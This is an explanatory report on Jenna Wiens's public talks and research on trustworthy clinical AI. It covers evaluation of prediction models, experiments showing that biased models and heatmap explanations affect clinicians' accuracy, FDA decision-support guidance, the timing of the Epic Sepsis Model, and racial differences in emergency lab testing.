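# Jenna Wiens's public talks and interviews on trustworthy clinical AI

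## Who Jenna Wiens is and what she has said in public

Jenna Wiens is a computer scientist at the University of Michigan who develops machine-learning software for hospitals and studies how doctors, nurses and pharmacists work with it. Such software derives its rules from examples. *The Right Prediction at the Right Time* (2026), Duke University's announcement of a seminar she gave that May, lists her as associate professor of computer science and engineering, associate director of Michigan's Artificial Intelligence Lab and co-director of AI & Digital Health Innovation, the university's center for AI research in medicine. She completed her PhD at MIT in 2014 with a thesis on preventing infections that patients catch in hospital. Much of her work, then and since, concerns *Clostridioides difficile* (C. difficile), a gut bacterium that causes diarrhea and inflammation of the colon and can kill.

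She has also spent about a decade working on the institutions behind this research. AI & Digital Health Innovation grew out of Precision Health, a program that Michigan started in 2017 and relaunched under the new name in March 2025. It gives researchers secure access to de-identified information on more than 5 million patients, according to *A new era in AI health research*, Michigan Engineering's interview with Wiens. She also co-founded e-HAIL, a network of about 100 researchers from engineering and medicine. About 20 of them meet every two weeks to comment on one another's ideas, typically for grant proposals. Michael Sjoding, a Michigan physician who specializes in lung disease and intensive care, is one of her longtime collaborators.

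### What a prediction model does and how researchers test it

Most of Wiens's public remarks concern clinical prediction models, software that uses a patient's data to estimate how likely a diagnosis or event is. The data can include lab results, vital signs, medications and X-rays. The output is usually a number, such as a 7% risk that the patient will develop a C. difficile infection during their hospital stay. The hospital picks a threshold, and the software alerts staff to every patient whose risk is above it. With a lower threshold, the software flags more of the patients who will fall ill, but it also raises more false alarms.

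Developers generally begin with a retrospective evaluation, in which they run the model on records of past patients and compare its estimates with what happened. This is quick because the outcomes are already on file. But old records can contain information that wasn't available when a prediction would have been useful, such as billing codes that staff add after a visit, and medical practice may have changed since. In a prospective evaluation, researchers test the model on new patients as their data arrive, in the setting where the hospital will use it, and must wait for the outcomes.

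Either kind of test commonly yields an AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". If we draw 100 random pairs of patients, each with one patient who developed the infection and one who did not, a model with an AUROC of 0.80 gives the higher risk score to the infected patient in about 80 pairs. Guessing would get about 50 pairs right, an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect model would get all 100, an AUROC of 1.0. The AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients, so a nurse cannot work out from it how many alerts will be false.

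### The 2019 roadmap

In April 2018 Wiens talked about her infection models on The Women in Tech Show, a podcast for people who work in technology. The episode, *Computational Models in Healthcare with Jenna Wiens* (2018), lists its subjects as the data that help to predict a hospital infection, the algorithms, and the different ways of building a model for a hospital. Her fullest statement of how such work should proceed is *Do no harm: a roadmap for responsible machine learning for health care*, which she wrote with Saria, Goldenberg and ten other co-authors and which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2019. The paper grew out of a workshop at a 2018 conference on machine learning for healthcare and is addressed to researchers, hospital leaders, regulators and the staff who would use the software.

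They complained that hospitals had put few of the many published models into use, partly because computer scientists were working apart from everyone else. They recommended that a team work in seven stages: choose a problem that matters clinically, develop the model on suitable data, consider the ethical implications, evaluate the model rigorously, report the results carefully, deploy the model responsibly, and plan early for regulation if it is to become a product.

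The warning about AUROC comes up in two of these stages, first in the choice of problem. In a popular benchmark, researchers used data from the first 48 hours to predict which intensive-care patients would die in hospital, and models had reached an AUROC of about 0.9. Wiens and colleagues pointed out that a model can score this well by detecting the pattern of end-of-life care. Its alerts would then concern patients the staff already know are dying, so nobody would act differently.

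Their other objection is that AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including ones no hospital would choose. This matters when a condition is rare. In an invented example, 10 of 1,000 patients will develop a C. difficile infection, and a model with an AUROC near 0.9 flags 8 of them along with one in five of the other 990. Staff would receive 206 alerts, of which 8, about 4%, would be correct. The roadmap therefore recommends using a realistic threshold to measure sensitivity (the share of true cases the model catches) and positive predictive value (the share of alerts that are correct). It also describes a "number needed to benefit", which is the number of patients flagged per true case multiplied by the number of true cases doctors must treat for one patient to benefit. In the example, staff see about 26 alerts per true case. If one in five treated patients benefits, they would see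 roughly 130 alerts for each patient helped.

A retrospective score can also be wrong because information about the answer has leaked into the test. If a patient has several X-rays and some land in the training data and others in the test data, the test no longer measures performance on new patients. Information also leaked in work on C. difficile, where clinicians reviewed the medications that a model associated with high risk and found oral vancomycin, a treatment for the infection. The model was partly detecting that doctors already suspected C. difficile. The researchers fixed this by training only on data up to two days before the diagnosis. Knowing what the model relied on helped experts find the fault before anyone used the model. In a randomized experiment published in 2023 in *JAMA*, the journal of the American Medical Association, Wiens, Sjoding and others tested whether such information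 also protects a clinician who is looking at a single prediction.

Wiens and her co-authors called it critical to run a model in "silent" mode before using it in care. In this mode, the software makes predictions on current patients in real time and clinical experts review the errors, but nobody acts on the output. A hospital should test whether the tool is beneficial only after this step. They thought randomized trials were often the cleanest method, but when a tool changes how staff work, randomizing individual patients forces the same clinicians to switch between two routines. They suggested stepped-wedge trials, in which units adopt the tool one after another, or before-and-after comparisons that correct for the season. They also wanted frequent monitoring once the tool was in use, because patients and protocols change.

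The roadmap is a perspective article. Its argument is based on cases and it contains no new experiment, so it cannot show that teams who follow the seven stages get better results for patients. Some co-authors also had financial interests, including Suchi Saria, who had founded Bayesian Health and held equity in it. According to the article's disclosure, the work could affect the company's value. Wiens declared a board seat at the non-profit behind the conference, which reimbursed her registration and travel.

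### Talks and interviews since 2020

Over the next two years, Wiens presented a shorter version of the argument at seminars. In *From Diagnosis to Treatment*, the abstract of an online talk on 9 December, Wiens (2020) argued that AI tools should augment clinicians, not replace them, because the tools make mistakes and rarely capture everything that matters in a complicated case. She used the same abstract for a data-science audience in Chicago on 8 November 2021 (UChicago Data Science Institute, *From Diagnosis to Treatment*, 2021). For a seminar that a data-science center and a digital-health center held jointly in Melbourne, she added a simple index of patient deterioration that worked across hospitals and lessons from putting an infection-risk tool into use (Melbourne Centre for Data Science, *From Diagnosis to Treatment*).

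Half of the 2020 talk dealt with reinforcement learning, in which software learns from sequences of past decisions and their results which action tends to turn out best. The software usually recommends a single action. On her University of Michigan research page, Wiens describes an alternative from her group, the "set-valued policy", which returns several treatments of nearly equal expected value. The doctor and patient then choose among them using knowledge the software lacks, such as which side effects the patient would mind most. The algorithm is designed to leave part of the choice open, which is consistent with her talk of augmenting clinicians.

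On 28 February 2024, *JAMA* released a podcast in which its editor in chief, Kirsten Bibbins-Domingo, interviewed Wiens. The journal's announcement (JAMA Medical News, 2024) listed the topics as shortcuts and automation bias in clinical AI, and how people might work with the software to provide better care, but it attributed no particular claim to Wiens. A shortcut is a feature that correlates with a diagnosis in the training data but is not a sound reason for making it. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it to be wrong. Wiens explained shortcuts herself in Michigan Medicine's press release on the 2023 experiment, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. She said that if doctors have underdiagnosed heart failure in women, a model could learn to associate being female with low risk, and clinicians who relied on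 it could amplify the bias.

The early 2025 interview with Michigan Engineering was mostly about the relaunched center, and its readers were the college's own audience. Asked how AI could improve care, Wiens said that tools had been in use for years but that "they don't always live up to their potential in real-world situations", citing her group's earlier research. She wanted to close the gap between the technology and conditions on the ward. She also hoped that software would take over transcription and summarizing so that doctors could pay more attention to their patients.

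Later that year she signed the report of the JAMA Summit on AI, in which Ross, Saria and colleagues (2025) called both the potential benefits and the risks of AI in health care massive. Because so many people signed the report, it is weak evidence of what any one of them thinks.

In January 2026 Wiens and Sjoding gave a joint interview, *AI in healthcare*, again for a general university readership. Moore asked why engineers and clinicians need each other, and Wiens said that without clinical collaborators the work "could be dangerous". Her example was an early X-ray model that pointed to heart failure because of a pacemaker. She also said that her group's C. difficile model was now part of the health record and of pharmacists' routine at Michigan Medicine, the university's hospital system. She said it was "moving the needle" on antimicrobial stewardship, the effort to avoid needless use of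 drugs such as antibiotics, but gave no figures for this in the interview.

Sjoding and Wiens emphasized different things about AI scribes, which listen to a medical visit and draft the clinical note. Sjoding said colleagues were enthusiastic about no longer spending hours at home each night on documentation. Wiens said a complete draft might not be the best thing to give a doctor, because she wanted the tool to leave room for the doctor's knowledge and experience.

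Her seminars in the spring of 2026 turned to evaluation. On 17 April she was the featured speaker at UCSF's *Implementation and Evaluation of AI in Real-World Clinical Settings* (2026). On 13 May she spoke to biostatisticians and health-AI researchers at Duke University. In the abstract for that talk, she wrote that more than two-thirds of US hospitals use predictive models but that patient outcomes have not consistently improved as a result. She proposed that developers start from the clinical goal, such as fewer deaths from sepsis (a life-threatening response to infection), and judge a model by whether it helps the clinicians who use it reach that goal. In e-HAIL's *Collaboration Stories*, she describes a similar approach with new collaborators, whom she asks what they would do with a tool that predicted the outcome with complete accuracy.

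### What she recommends

Four recommendations recur in this material:

- Hospitals should test a model on current patients, in the place where they mean to use it, before anyone acts on its predictions.
- They should keep checking the model after deployment, because patients and medical practice change.
- Developers should look for bias in the data and in the model's errors, since records reflect unequal access to care and unequal diagnosis.
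- Nobody should count on an explanation beside a prediction to protect clinicians from a faulty model.

The first two appear most fully in the roadmap, which she wrote with twelve others. The fourth is a later conclusion from the 2023 experiment. In 2019 she and her co-authors valued explanations as a way for experts to find faults during development, which is compatible with that conclusion.

Wiens also holds that AI should inform clinicians but leave the decision to them. "It's ultimately the clinician that's making the diagnostic decision," she told Moore. This makes clear who is responsible, but it works as a safeguard only if clinicians can tell when the software is wrong, and automation bias is a reason to doubt that they always can. Her group is therefore studying whether software should withhold the predictions most likely to be unreliable.

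Wiens builds prediction models and wants hospitals to use them. She told e-HAIL that it is gratifying when something her team made is "driving clinical care decisions at the bedside". She therefore knows well how such tools fail, but she also has a professional stake in the view that careful work can make them succeed. She said she began by assuming that clever machine learning was at least 90% of a project, but her research page now says that preparing the data is more than 90% of the work. In her first year at Michigan, she sat in many meetings where she had to tell people that they did not need machine learning at all, or that an existing tool would do.

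## The randomized study of whether explanations protect clinicians from biased AI

Wiens's two examples of shortcuts both involve heart failure, but the source of the fault is different in each. The first is the X-ray model that pointed to heart failure because of a pacemaker. Her group had trained it to find the cause of acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs cannot get enough oxygen into the blood or clear enough carbon dioxide from it. She told Moore that the model seemed to be doing well, and that the group found the problem when it looked at which parts of the images the model was using. Many patients with pacemakers do have heart failure, so a model that relies on the device will often be right, but it will be wrong about a patient who has one only for a slow heartbeat. Wiens worried that the model would perform poorly if the relationship between pacemakers and heart failure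 changed.

In her example of underdiagnosed women, some women in the training data had heart failure that their charts do not list, so a model that learns to give women low risk scores will match those charts. A retrospective evaluation that checks the model against the same charts won't expose the problem. Inspecting the model may not help much either, because a patient's sex, unlike a pacemaker, is not a distinct object on an X-ray. Unequal laboratory testing can distort records in a similar way.

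### The safeguard and the FDA's guidance

Many researchers and regulators hoped that clinicians could catch such faults if the software showed them what it had relied on. For example, a doctor who saw that a model had diagnosed heart failure from a pacemaker would disregard the prediction. But the doctor would have to look at the explanation, understand it, recognize that the reasoning is unsound, and then trust their own judgment over the model's.

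US law includes a version of this idea. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software that meets four criteria is not a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not regulate it as one. The fourth criterion is that the software's maker intends health professionals to be able to independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

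The FDA's September 2022 guidance set out how developers could satisfy this criterion. In *Clinical Decision Support Software Final Guidance*, two agency officials, Fulmer and Paulsen (2022), told developers to describe in plain language the algorithm's logic or methods, the data it relied on and the results of clinical validation studies. They also said the software should display relevant facts about the individual patient, including what was unknown. According to the transcript in Innolitics' *FDA Guidance Clinical Decision Support Software*, the agency believed this would help clinicians understand how the logic applied to their patient.

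The FDA revised its guidance on clinical decision support software on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January (Faruq and Deoras, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, 2026). The agency now recommends "a summary of the general approach", which "could include" the logic or methods, at a level of detail that suits the user. It also wants developers to avoid information overload. Two lawyers, Gonzalez and Newberger, read this as asking for less detailed disclosure than before (*A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, 2026). The law firm Covington pointed out that most of the 2022 recommendations survive, and that the agency still does not directly address how AI products could meet the criteria (*5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026).

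The revision also changed how the FDA handles automation bias. In 2022 the agency warned that users were more likely to accept a single answer uncritically than a list of options, and it treated software that gave only one answer as a device. Gonzalez and Newberger note that the revision removed this language. The agency now intends not to enforce its device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other criteria are met. It moved a general warning about automation bias to the discussion of the fourth criterion. The FDA therefore now relies somewhat more on the clinician's independent review while asking developers for somewhat less information to support it. The guidance is not binding, and the agency's thinking on newer systems is unsettled. In August, FDA (2026) asked for public comment on how to regulate devices that use generative AI.

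Neither version calls for heatmaps. The transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) shows that software that analyzes a medical image also fails the first criterion, so an X-ray model is a regulated device whatever explanation comes with it. The experiment by Wiens and her colleagues is therefore relevant to the assumption behind the fourth criterion, that clinicians who can see the basis for a recommendation will notice when it is bad. The experiment did not test the disclosures the FDA recommends, and a written warning about gaps in the training data might work better or worse than a heatmap.

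### How the experiment worked

Between April 2022 and January 2023, the researchers conducted an online survey of hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 states. Each participant read vignettes describing patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure, including their symptoms, examination findings, lab results and a chest X-ray. Participants made three judgments per vignette, deciding separately whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a lasting narrowing of the airways) were causes, since a patient could have more than one. The researchers measured accuracy as the share of correct judgments.

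The study used nine vignettes. The first two came without AI and set the baseline. The next six included a model's predictions, from a standard model in three and a systematically biased one in the other three. The ninth came with advice from a hypothetical colleague, according to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors. The researchers randomly assigned 226 of the 457 participating clinicians to see explanations with the predictions and the other 231 to see the predictions alone.

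The explanations were heatmaps, colored overlays marking the areas of the X-ray that had most influenced the model. With the standard model, these could fall on parts of the lung that a doctor would also examine. The biased models were designed to be wrong. One gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. According to the University of Michigan's press release, the team had trained this model to predict age and then presented it to clinicians as a predictor of pneumonia. Its heatmaps highlighted features outside the lungs, such as low bone density.

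### What happened to accuracy

Without AI, clinicians got 73.0% of their judgments right. The changes from that baseline were as follows.

| What clinicians saw | Change in percentage points (95% interval) | Resulting accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, no heatmap | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | 75.9% |
| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) | 77.4% |
| Biased model, no heatmap | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | 61.7% |
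| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) | 63.9% |

In 300 judgments about 100 patients, clinicians would be right about 219 times without AI, 185 times with the biased model, and 192 times with the biased model and its heatmaps. The biased model lowered accuracy roughly four times as much as a good model raised it. Most of the lost accuracy was in specificity, meaning that clinicians more often diagnosed conditions that patients did not have. This could lead them to give antibiotics to someone without pneumonia, for example.

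The researchers estimated that heatmaps recovered 2.3 points of the lost accuracy (the table gives 2.2 because of rounding). The 95% interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so the data are compatible with heatmaps making the loss slightly worse or recovering nearly two-thirds of it. The study therefore leaves open whether heatmaps help. The last row of the table gives firmer evidence that they did not make the biased model harmless. Even at the favorable end of the interval, clinicians who had both the biased model and its heatmaps were 4.9 points below their unaided accuracy.

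With the standard model, the group shown heatmaps gained 1.5 points more than the group without them. The intervals for the two gains overlap widely, so this difference could easily be chance.

### What the researchers and the press release said

In the university's press release, Wiens gave the reason for the experiment. If explanations helped clinicians identify incorrect reasoning, she said, this "could help mitigate the risks". She did not comment there on the size of the effect or on what hospitals should do about it.

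Sarah Jabbour, the doctoral student who was the paper's first author, told The Hospitalist that the team had used explanations it considered obvious, in which the model focused entirely on areas unrelated to the illness, and had expected participants to notice. She said this was "surprisingly not the case" and that the explanations had "seemingly no effect" on overreliance. In the press release, Sjoding discussed how hard the diagnosis is and said he thought it made sense that a model could improve accuracy.

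The press release opened with a stronger claim than any of theirs: "Clinicians aren't able to catch when an AI is providing bad advice". The experiment cannot support this because it measured average accuracy, which fell by 11 points but did not collapse, and some participants may well have spotted the fault and ignored the model. The release's headline, that biased AI could fool clinicians, was closer to the evidence.

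It is less clear why the heatmaps helped so little. According to Healthcare Dive, nearly 67% of participants did not know that a model could be systematically biased, so they may not have been looking for a fault. A heatmap also shows which parts of an image influenced a model, but not why. A doctor who saw bright patches over an elderly patient's bones had to infer that the model was using bone density as a proxy for age and basing its diagnosis of pneumonia on age. Doctors could easily have dismissed the patches as noise. The researchers suggested that training, or explanations in words, might work better.

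The setting limits what the study can show about care on a hospital ward. Participants answered a web survey, so they could not examine the patient, order another test or wait to see how a treatment worked, and their mistakes could not harm a real patient. They were also young, with a median age of 34. Radiologists, who read X-rays all day, might have learned more from the heatmaps. Half of the AI predictions came from a deliberately biased model, a far higher share than a hospital should encounter, so the 11-point loss is not an estimate of the harm in ordinary use. But the biases were also meant to be easy to see, and clinicians would presumably find subtler ones harder to detect.

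### Ordinary errors and withheld predictions

Wiens's group has since tested how clinicians are affected by errors that were not deliberately built into a model. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, again including Sjoding and Wiens, 2025) reports a study of 259 clinicians in nine states. Each saw nine cases of acute respiratory failure drawn from 45 real patients, the first three without AI. For conditions where the model's predictions were potentially harmful, clinicians chose the correct treatment 62% of the time when working alone and 50% when shown the predictions, almost all of which were plainly wrong. The 12-point drop is close to the one in the *JAMA* experiment, even though this model was not built to be biased. Extreme, artificial faults therefore don't fully explain the earlier result, though the researchers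 deliberately picked many cases that the model got wrong.

The study's main purpose was to test a different safeguard, selective prediction, in which software withholds the predictions most likely to mislead. For 134 of the clinicians, the software replaced its wrong predictions with a message that the model "defers to you". Earlier evaluations were mostly simulations that assumed people would then decide as they would without AI, but these clinicians did not. Withholding the predictions recovered part of the lost accuracy, but clinicians missed more treatments that patients needed, especially if they had never used AI in their practice. They may have taken a withheld prediction as a hint that nothing was wrong, even though they had all ticked a box confirming that it did not mean this. Jabbour and colleagues warned that undertreatment may do more harm than overtreatment in this condition.

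The researchers also decided which predictions to hide by using the true diagnoses, which software in a hospital could not have. They hid every wrong prediction and, for realism, a few correct ones. A real system would have to estimate which of its predictions were wrong and would fail to hide some of them.

### Other kinds of explanation and advice from language models

Heatmaps have not helped clinicians much in other research either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% with both a prediction and a heatmap, but the gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. The reviewers rated only eight of the studies they examined, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias. In the study they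 considered most rigorous, 118 non-experts understood and trusted counterfactual explanations more than two alternatives. Counterfactual explanations show how an image would have to change for the model's answer to change. The participants' trust in these explanations does not show that the explanations would help them catch errors.

Language models can cite published sources, a more familiar kind of evidence. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries 16 exam-style questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with citations, judged whether each citation supported it, and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones.

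The citations helped physicians when the model was right and hurt them when it was wrong. In 48 decisions, the physician started with the right answer and the model gave a wrong one. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) when they thought none of the citations supported the model, but in only 8 of 23 (34.8%) when they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomize how convincing the citations were. Wrong answers may have seemed better supported on harder questions, where physicians would be less sure anyway. Still, these physicians were reviewing the basis for a recommendation, as the FDA's fourth criterion describes, and the review led many of them to give up a correct answer.

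Clinicians have less time to check an AI's suggestions during a live conversation. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 family physicians in Spain conduct 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. They randomly assigned each case to be handled with or without an AI assistant that listened and suggested diagnoses. Physicians included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of cases with the assistant and 62.3% without it. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the physicians' first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time.

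Physicians who could not see the assistant's suggestions made the same mistake 38.8% of the time, so much of the error rate among those who could see them may not reflect automation bias. Difficult cases can mislead both doctors and computers. The 17-point difference between the groups was not statistically significant, but the study had so few physicians that it could have missed a real effect. One of the study's three authors works for the company that makes the assistant.

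Experience seems to give some protection against incorrect AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% when the suggestion was right to 19.8% when it was wrong, while very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The young participants in the *JAMA* experiment may therefore have been more susceptible than older colleagues, but long experience did not fully protect the radiologists.

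The harm to patients in practice would depend heavily on how often the software is wrong. In the randomized trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists worked with a model that gave a wrong prediction in only 120 of 5,264 observations. In 12 of them, a pathologist did worse by adopting the model's error, which is 0.2% of all observations but one in ten of those where the model was wrong. But AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that people monitor automated systems less carefully when those systems are highly reliable. If so, clinicians may become worse at catching a good model's rare mistakes after months of using it, and a survey of nine cases is too short to detect that.

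## What hospital records show about early warnings and unequal testing

The clinicians in these experiments had to catch a model's mistakes on the spot, but many such mistakes begin earlier, in the hospital records that developers use to build and test the model. A record contains measurements such as temperature and blood pressure, but it also reflects what the staff suspected and chose to do. For example, doctors order a blood culture, which checks the blood for microbes, when they think a patient may have a serious infection. A model trained on the record learns from the order as well as from the illness, so it may appear to predict a diagnosis that the doctor already suspected. And when nobody orders the test, the record may list a sick patient as healthy. Wiens's group published research on both problems in 2024.

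### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic's chief executive has said that the company's record software serves 54% of patients in the United States, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*. The Epic Sepsis Model, released in 2018, runs inside that software. It gives every hospital patient a score from 0 to 100 and updates it every 20 minutes. Epic built the model on data from three health organizations, none of them Michigan Medicine. The company suggested that hospitals set the alert threshold between 5 and 8, and Michigan Medicine chose 6.

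A different Michigan team, led by Andrew Wong and not including Wiens, evaluated the model in 2021. Their study covered 38,455 hospitalizations, McKnight's Senior Living reported. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) gives the AUROC as 0.63 and reports that, at a threshold of 6, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and 12% of its alerts were correct. In a statement carried in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic objected that the team had picked a low threshold, which suits a rapid response team that wants to check more patients. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms but not changed the AUROC.

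In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) asked whether the model's correct predictions came early enough to be useful. Wiens was the corresponding author. The team studied 77,582 adult hospitalizations at Michigan Medicine between October 2018 and December 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. The hospital was already running the model, so the researchers could retrieve the scores it had produced. They counted a patient as septic once the chart met either of two official definitions and recorded when this happened.

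Charts don't record when a doctor first suspects sepsis, so the researchers dated recognition to the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, which can build up in the blood during sepsis. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the definition.

For each hospitalization, the researchers kept the model's highest score up to a chosen cut-off time, because an alert goes off the first time the score crosses the threshold. They then moved the cut-off time earlier and recalculated.

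| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before a blood culture order | 0.53 | – | 5.9% |
| Before any of the four kinds of order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The press release's 87%, 62% and 53% are the top three AUROCs written as percentages. The release omits the 0.47 from the strictest test, in which an order of any kind ends the count. The percentages are easy to misread. According to the release, the model "could correctly identify a high-risk patient 87% of the time", which sounds like the share of sepsis cases it caught. That share was 79%, and it fell to 38% at the cut-off for which the release gives 62%. In the bottom row, 5% of alerts were correct, while 4.9% of all the hospitalizations involved sepsis, so a flagged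 patient was about as likely to develop sepsis as anyone else on the wards.

To see why the cut-off matters, suppose a patient develops a fever and low blood pressure. At 2:00 pm a doctor orders a blood culture and antibiotics. The orders enter the record, the score rises, and at 2:20 the software sends an alert. At 2:50 the lab results come back and the patient meets the definition of sepsis. A conventional evaluation would credit the model with a half-hour warning, although the doctor had acted 20 minutes before the alert. The alert might still remind someone to give fluids, but it comes too late to prompt the blood culture.

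Wiens suggested in the press release that some of the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion that the patient has sepsis". The model used antibiotics as an input, which supports her explanation. The fault resembles the roadmap's C. difficile example, in which a model relied on oral vancomycin.

But the model also had less information early on. Sepsis patients' charts held a median of 22 lab and medication orders when clinicians recognized the condition, compared with 79 when the patients met the definition. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but not doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 under the stricter cut-off, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. More than half of the Epic model's drop may therefore reflect how hard it is to predict sepsis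 from early data. The remaining 0.06 is a better, though rough, estimate of how much the model relied on clinicians' suspicion.

### Epic's reply

Epic's reply was about a different outcome, whether patients do better when a hospital uses the model. A spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that organizations with other workflows had published positive results for the same model. The spokesperson cited antibiotics given about 40 minutes sooner, no increase in antibiotic use, and 44% lower odds of dying from sepsis.

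The mortality figure matches a before-and-after study at a single hospital. Dutta and colleagues think that study is open to serious bias because it used billing codes to identify sepsis patients. When a hospital starts a campaign against sepsis, staff may record more mild cases, which lowers the death rate among recorded cases even if care hasn't improved.

The 40-minute figure probably comes from stronger evidence. Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues ran a randomized study of the model among emergency patients at MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, as described in Contagion's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*. This result is compatible with the Michigan one. In the Michigan sepsis cases, the earliest order was a lactate test 47% of the time and antibiotics only 24% of the time. An alert that arrives between the lactate test and the antibiotics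 is too late by Kamran and colleagues' standard, but it could still get the patient antibiotics sooner. Old charts can't show how often this happens because they don't show what the doctor would have done without the alert.

Differences between hospitals may also affect how well the Epic sepsis model predicts sepsis. In *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, Malcom reported on a study of nine hospitals and more than 800,000 patient encounters, in which the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. It is hard for the model to perform well at a large academic center like Michigan Medicine.

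A 2026 preprint, *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow*, appears to support Epic more strongly. Its authors compared 14,254 encounters from the four months after one health system began showing clinicians the model's output with 86,884 encounters from before. They used the earlier data to estimate what would have happened without the model. In-hospital mortality was 1.21%, compared with an expected 1.82%, and antibiotic use was 43.5%, compared with an expected 47.0%.

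This is weak support for the claim about the model Kamran and colleagues tested. The abstract gives no version number, and Epic had released a substantially different second version in 2022, before the study began. The size of the effect is also hard to believe. Deaths were a third lower than expected, and Kamran and colleagues say sepsis contributes to about a third of US hospital deaths. If that share held in this health system, the alerts would have had to prevent nearly every death involving sepsis to account for the whole difference, so something else probably changed as well. The study had no comparison group of hospitals without the model, and its four months ended on 26 December, before most of the winter.

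### The second version

There is better evidence that Epic fixed much of the timing problem. Wong, who had led the 2021 evaluation, worked with Currey, Sjoding, Tarabichi and others on *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), which followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems. Each system had first tuned the new version to its own past patients. Counting only predictions made before clinicians' first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the team found AUROCs from 0.80 at Michigan to 0.90 at MetroHealth. By Epic's count, however, more than 100 organizations were still using the original version in August 2025.

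Dutta and colleagues used Kamran and colleagues' method to test the second version on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital system that was running it in silent mode. Under Sepsis-3, a common research definition of sepsis, the AUROC did not drop when they excluded predictions made after orders for blood cultures or antibiotics, but it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they excluded predictions made after a lactate order. They concluded that the model had not degraded significantly. That seems generous given the lactate result, though 0.75 is still far better than guessing.

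An AUROC also depends on how researchers score a tool that makes a new prediction every 15 minutes. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, scored the second version in two ways on the same 31,951 hospitalizations in the Boston area. They first used one score per hospitalization, taking the highest in the eight hours before sepsis or, for patients without sepsis, the highest of the whole stay. The AUROC was 0.86, with about 6 false alerts for every true one. They also checked hour by hour whether a recent high score preceded sepsis in the next eight hours. By that method, the AUROC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. Ward staff receive alerts as they come, so the hourly results are closer to their experience. The hospitals had not tuned the model to their own patients, which may have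 lowered both results.

### Unequal testing in the emergency department

Under the Sepsis-3 definition, a patient counts as having sepsis only if clinicians ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. Wong and colleagues acknowledged that their count therefore missed anyone whose sepsis was never treated. They also checked the model's accuracy by race and found no major disparity beyond what differences in sepsis rates would explain. But this check leaves out sick patients whom nobody tested, so the result would look reassuring even if most of those patients came from one group.

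Wiens's group looked for such a pattern in emergency departments. *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024) used records from Michigan Medicine and from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, whose data many AI researchers use to train their models. The white patients were typically nine years older, and nurses had rated them as slightly more urgent. To keep these differences from skewing the comparison, the researchers paired each Black patient's visit with a white patient's visit at the same hospital, matching exactly on age, sex, main complaint and triage score (the nurse's rating of urgency). They dropped visits with no match, which left 235,830 visits.

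Matching removed most of the gap. In Boston, the difference in the rate of complete blood counts, a routine test, shrank from 9.1 percentage points to 1.7. These differences remained:

| Test | Boston: white rate minus Black rate | Michigan: white rate minus Black rate |
|---|---|---|
| Complete blood count | +1.7 points | +2.0 points |
| Metabolic panel | +1.5 points | +1.9 points |
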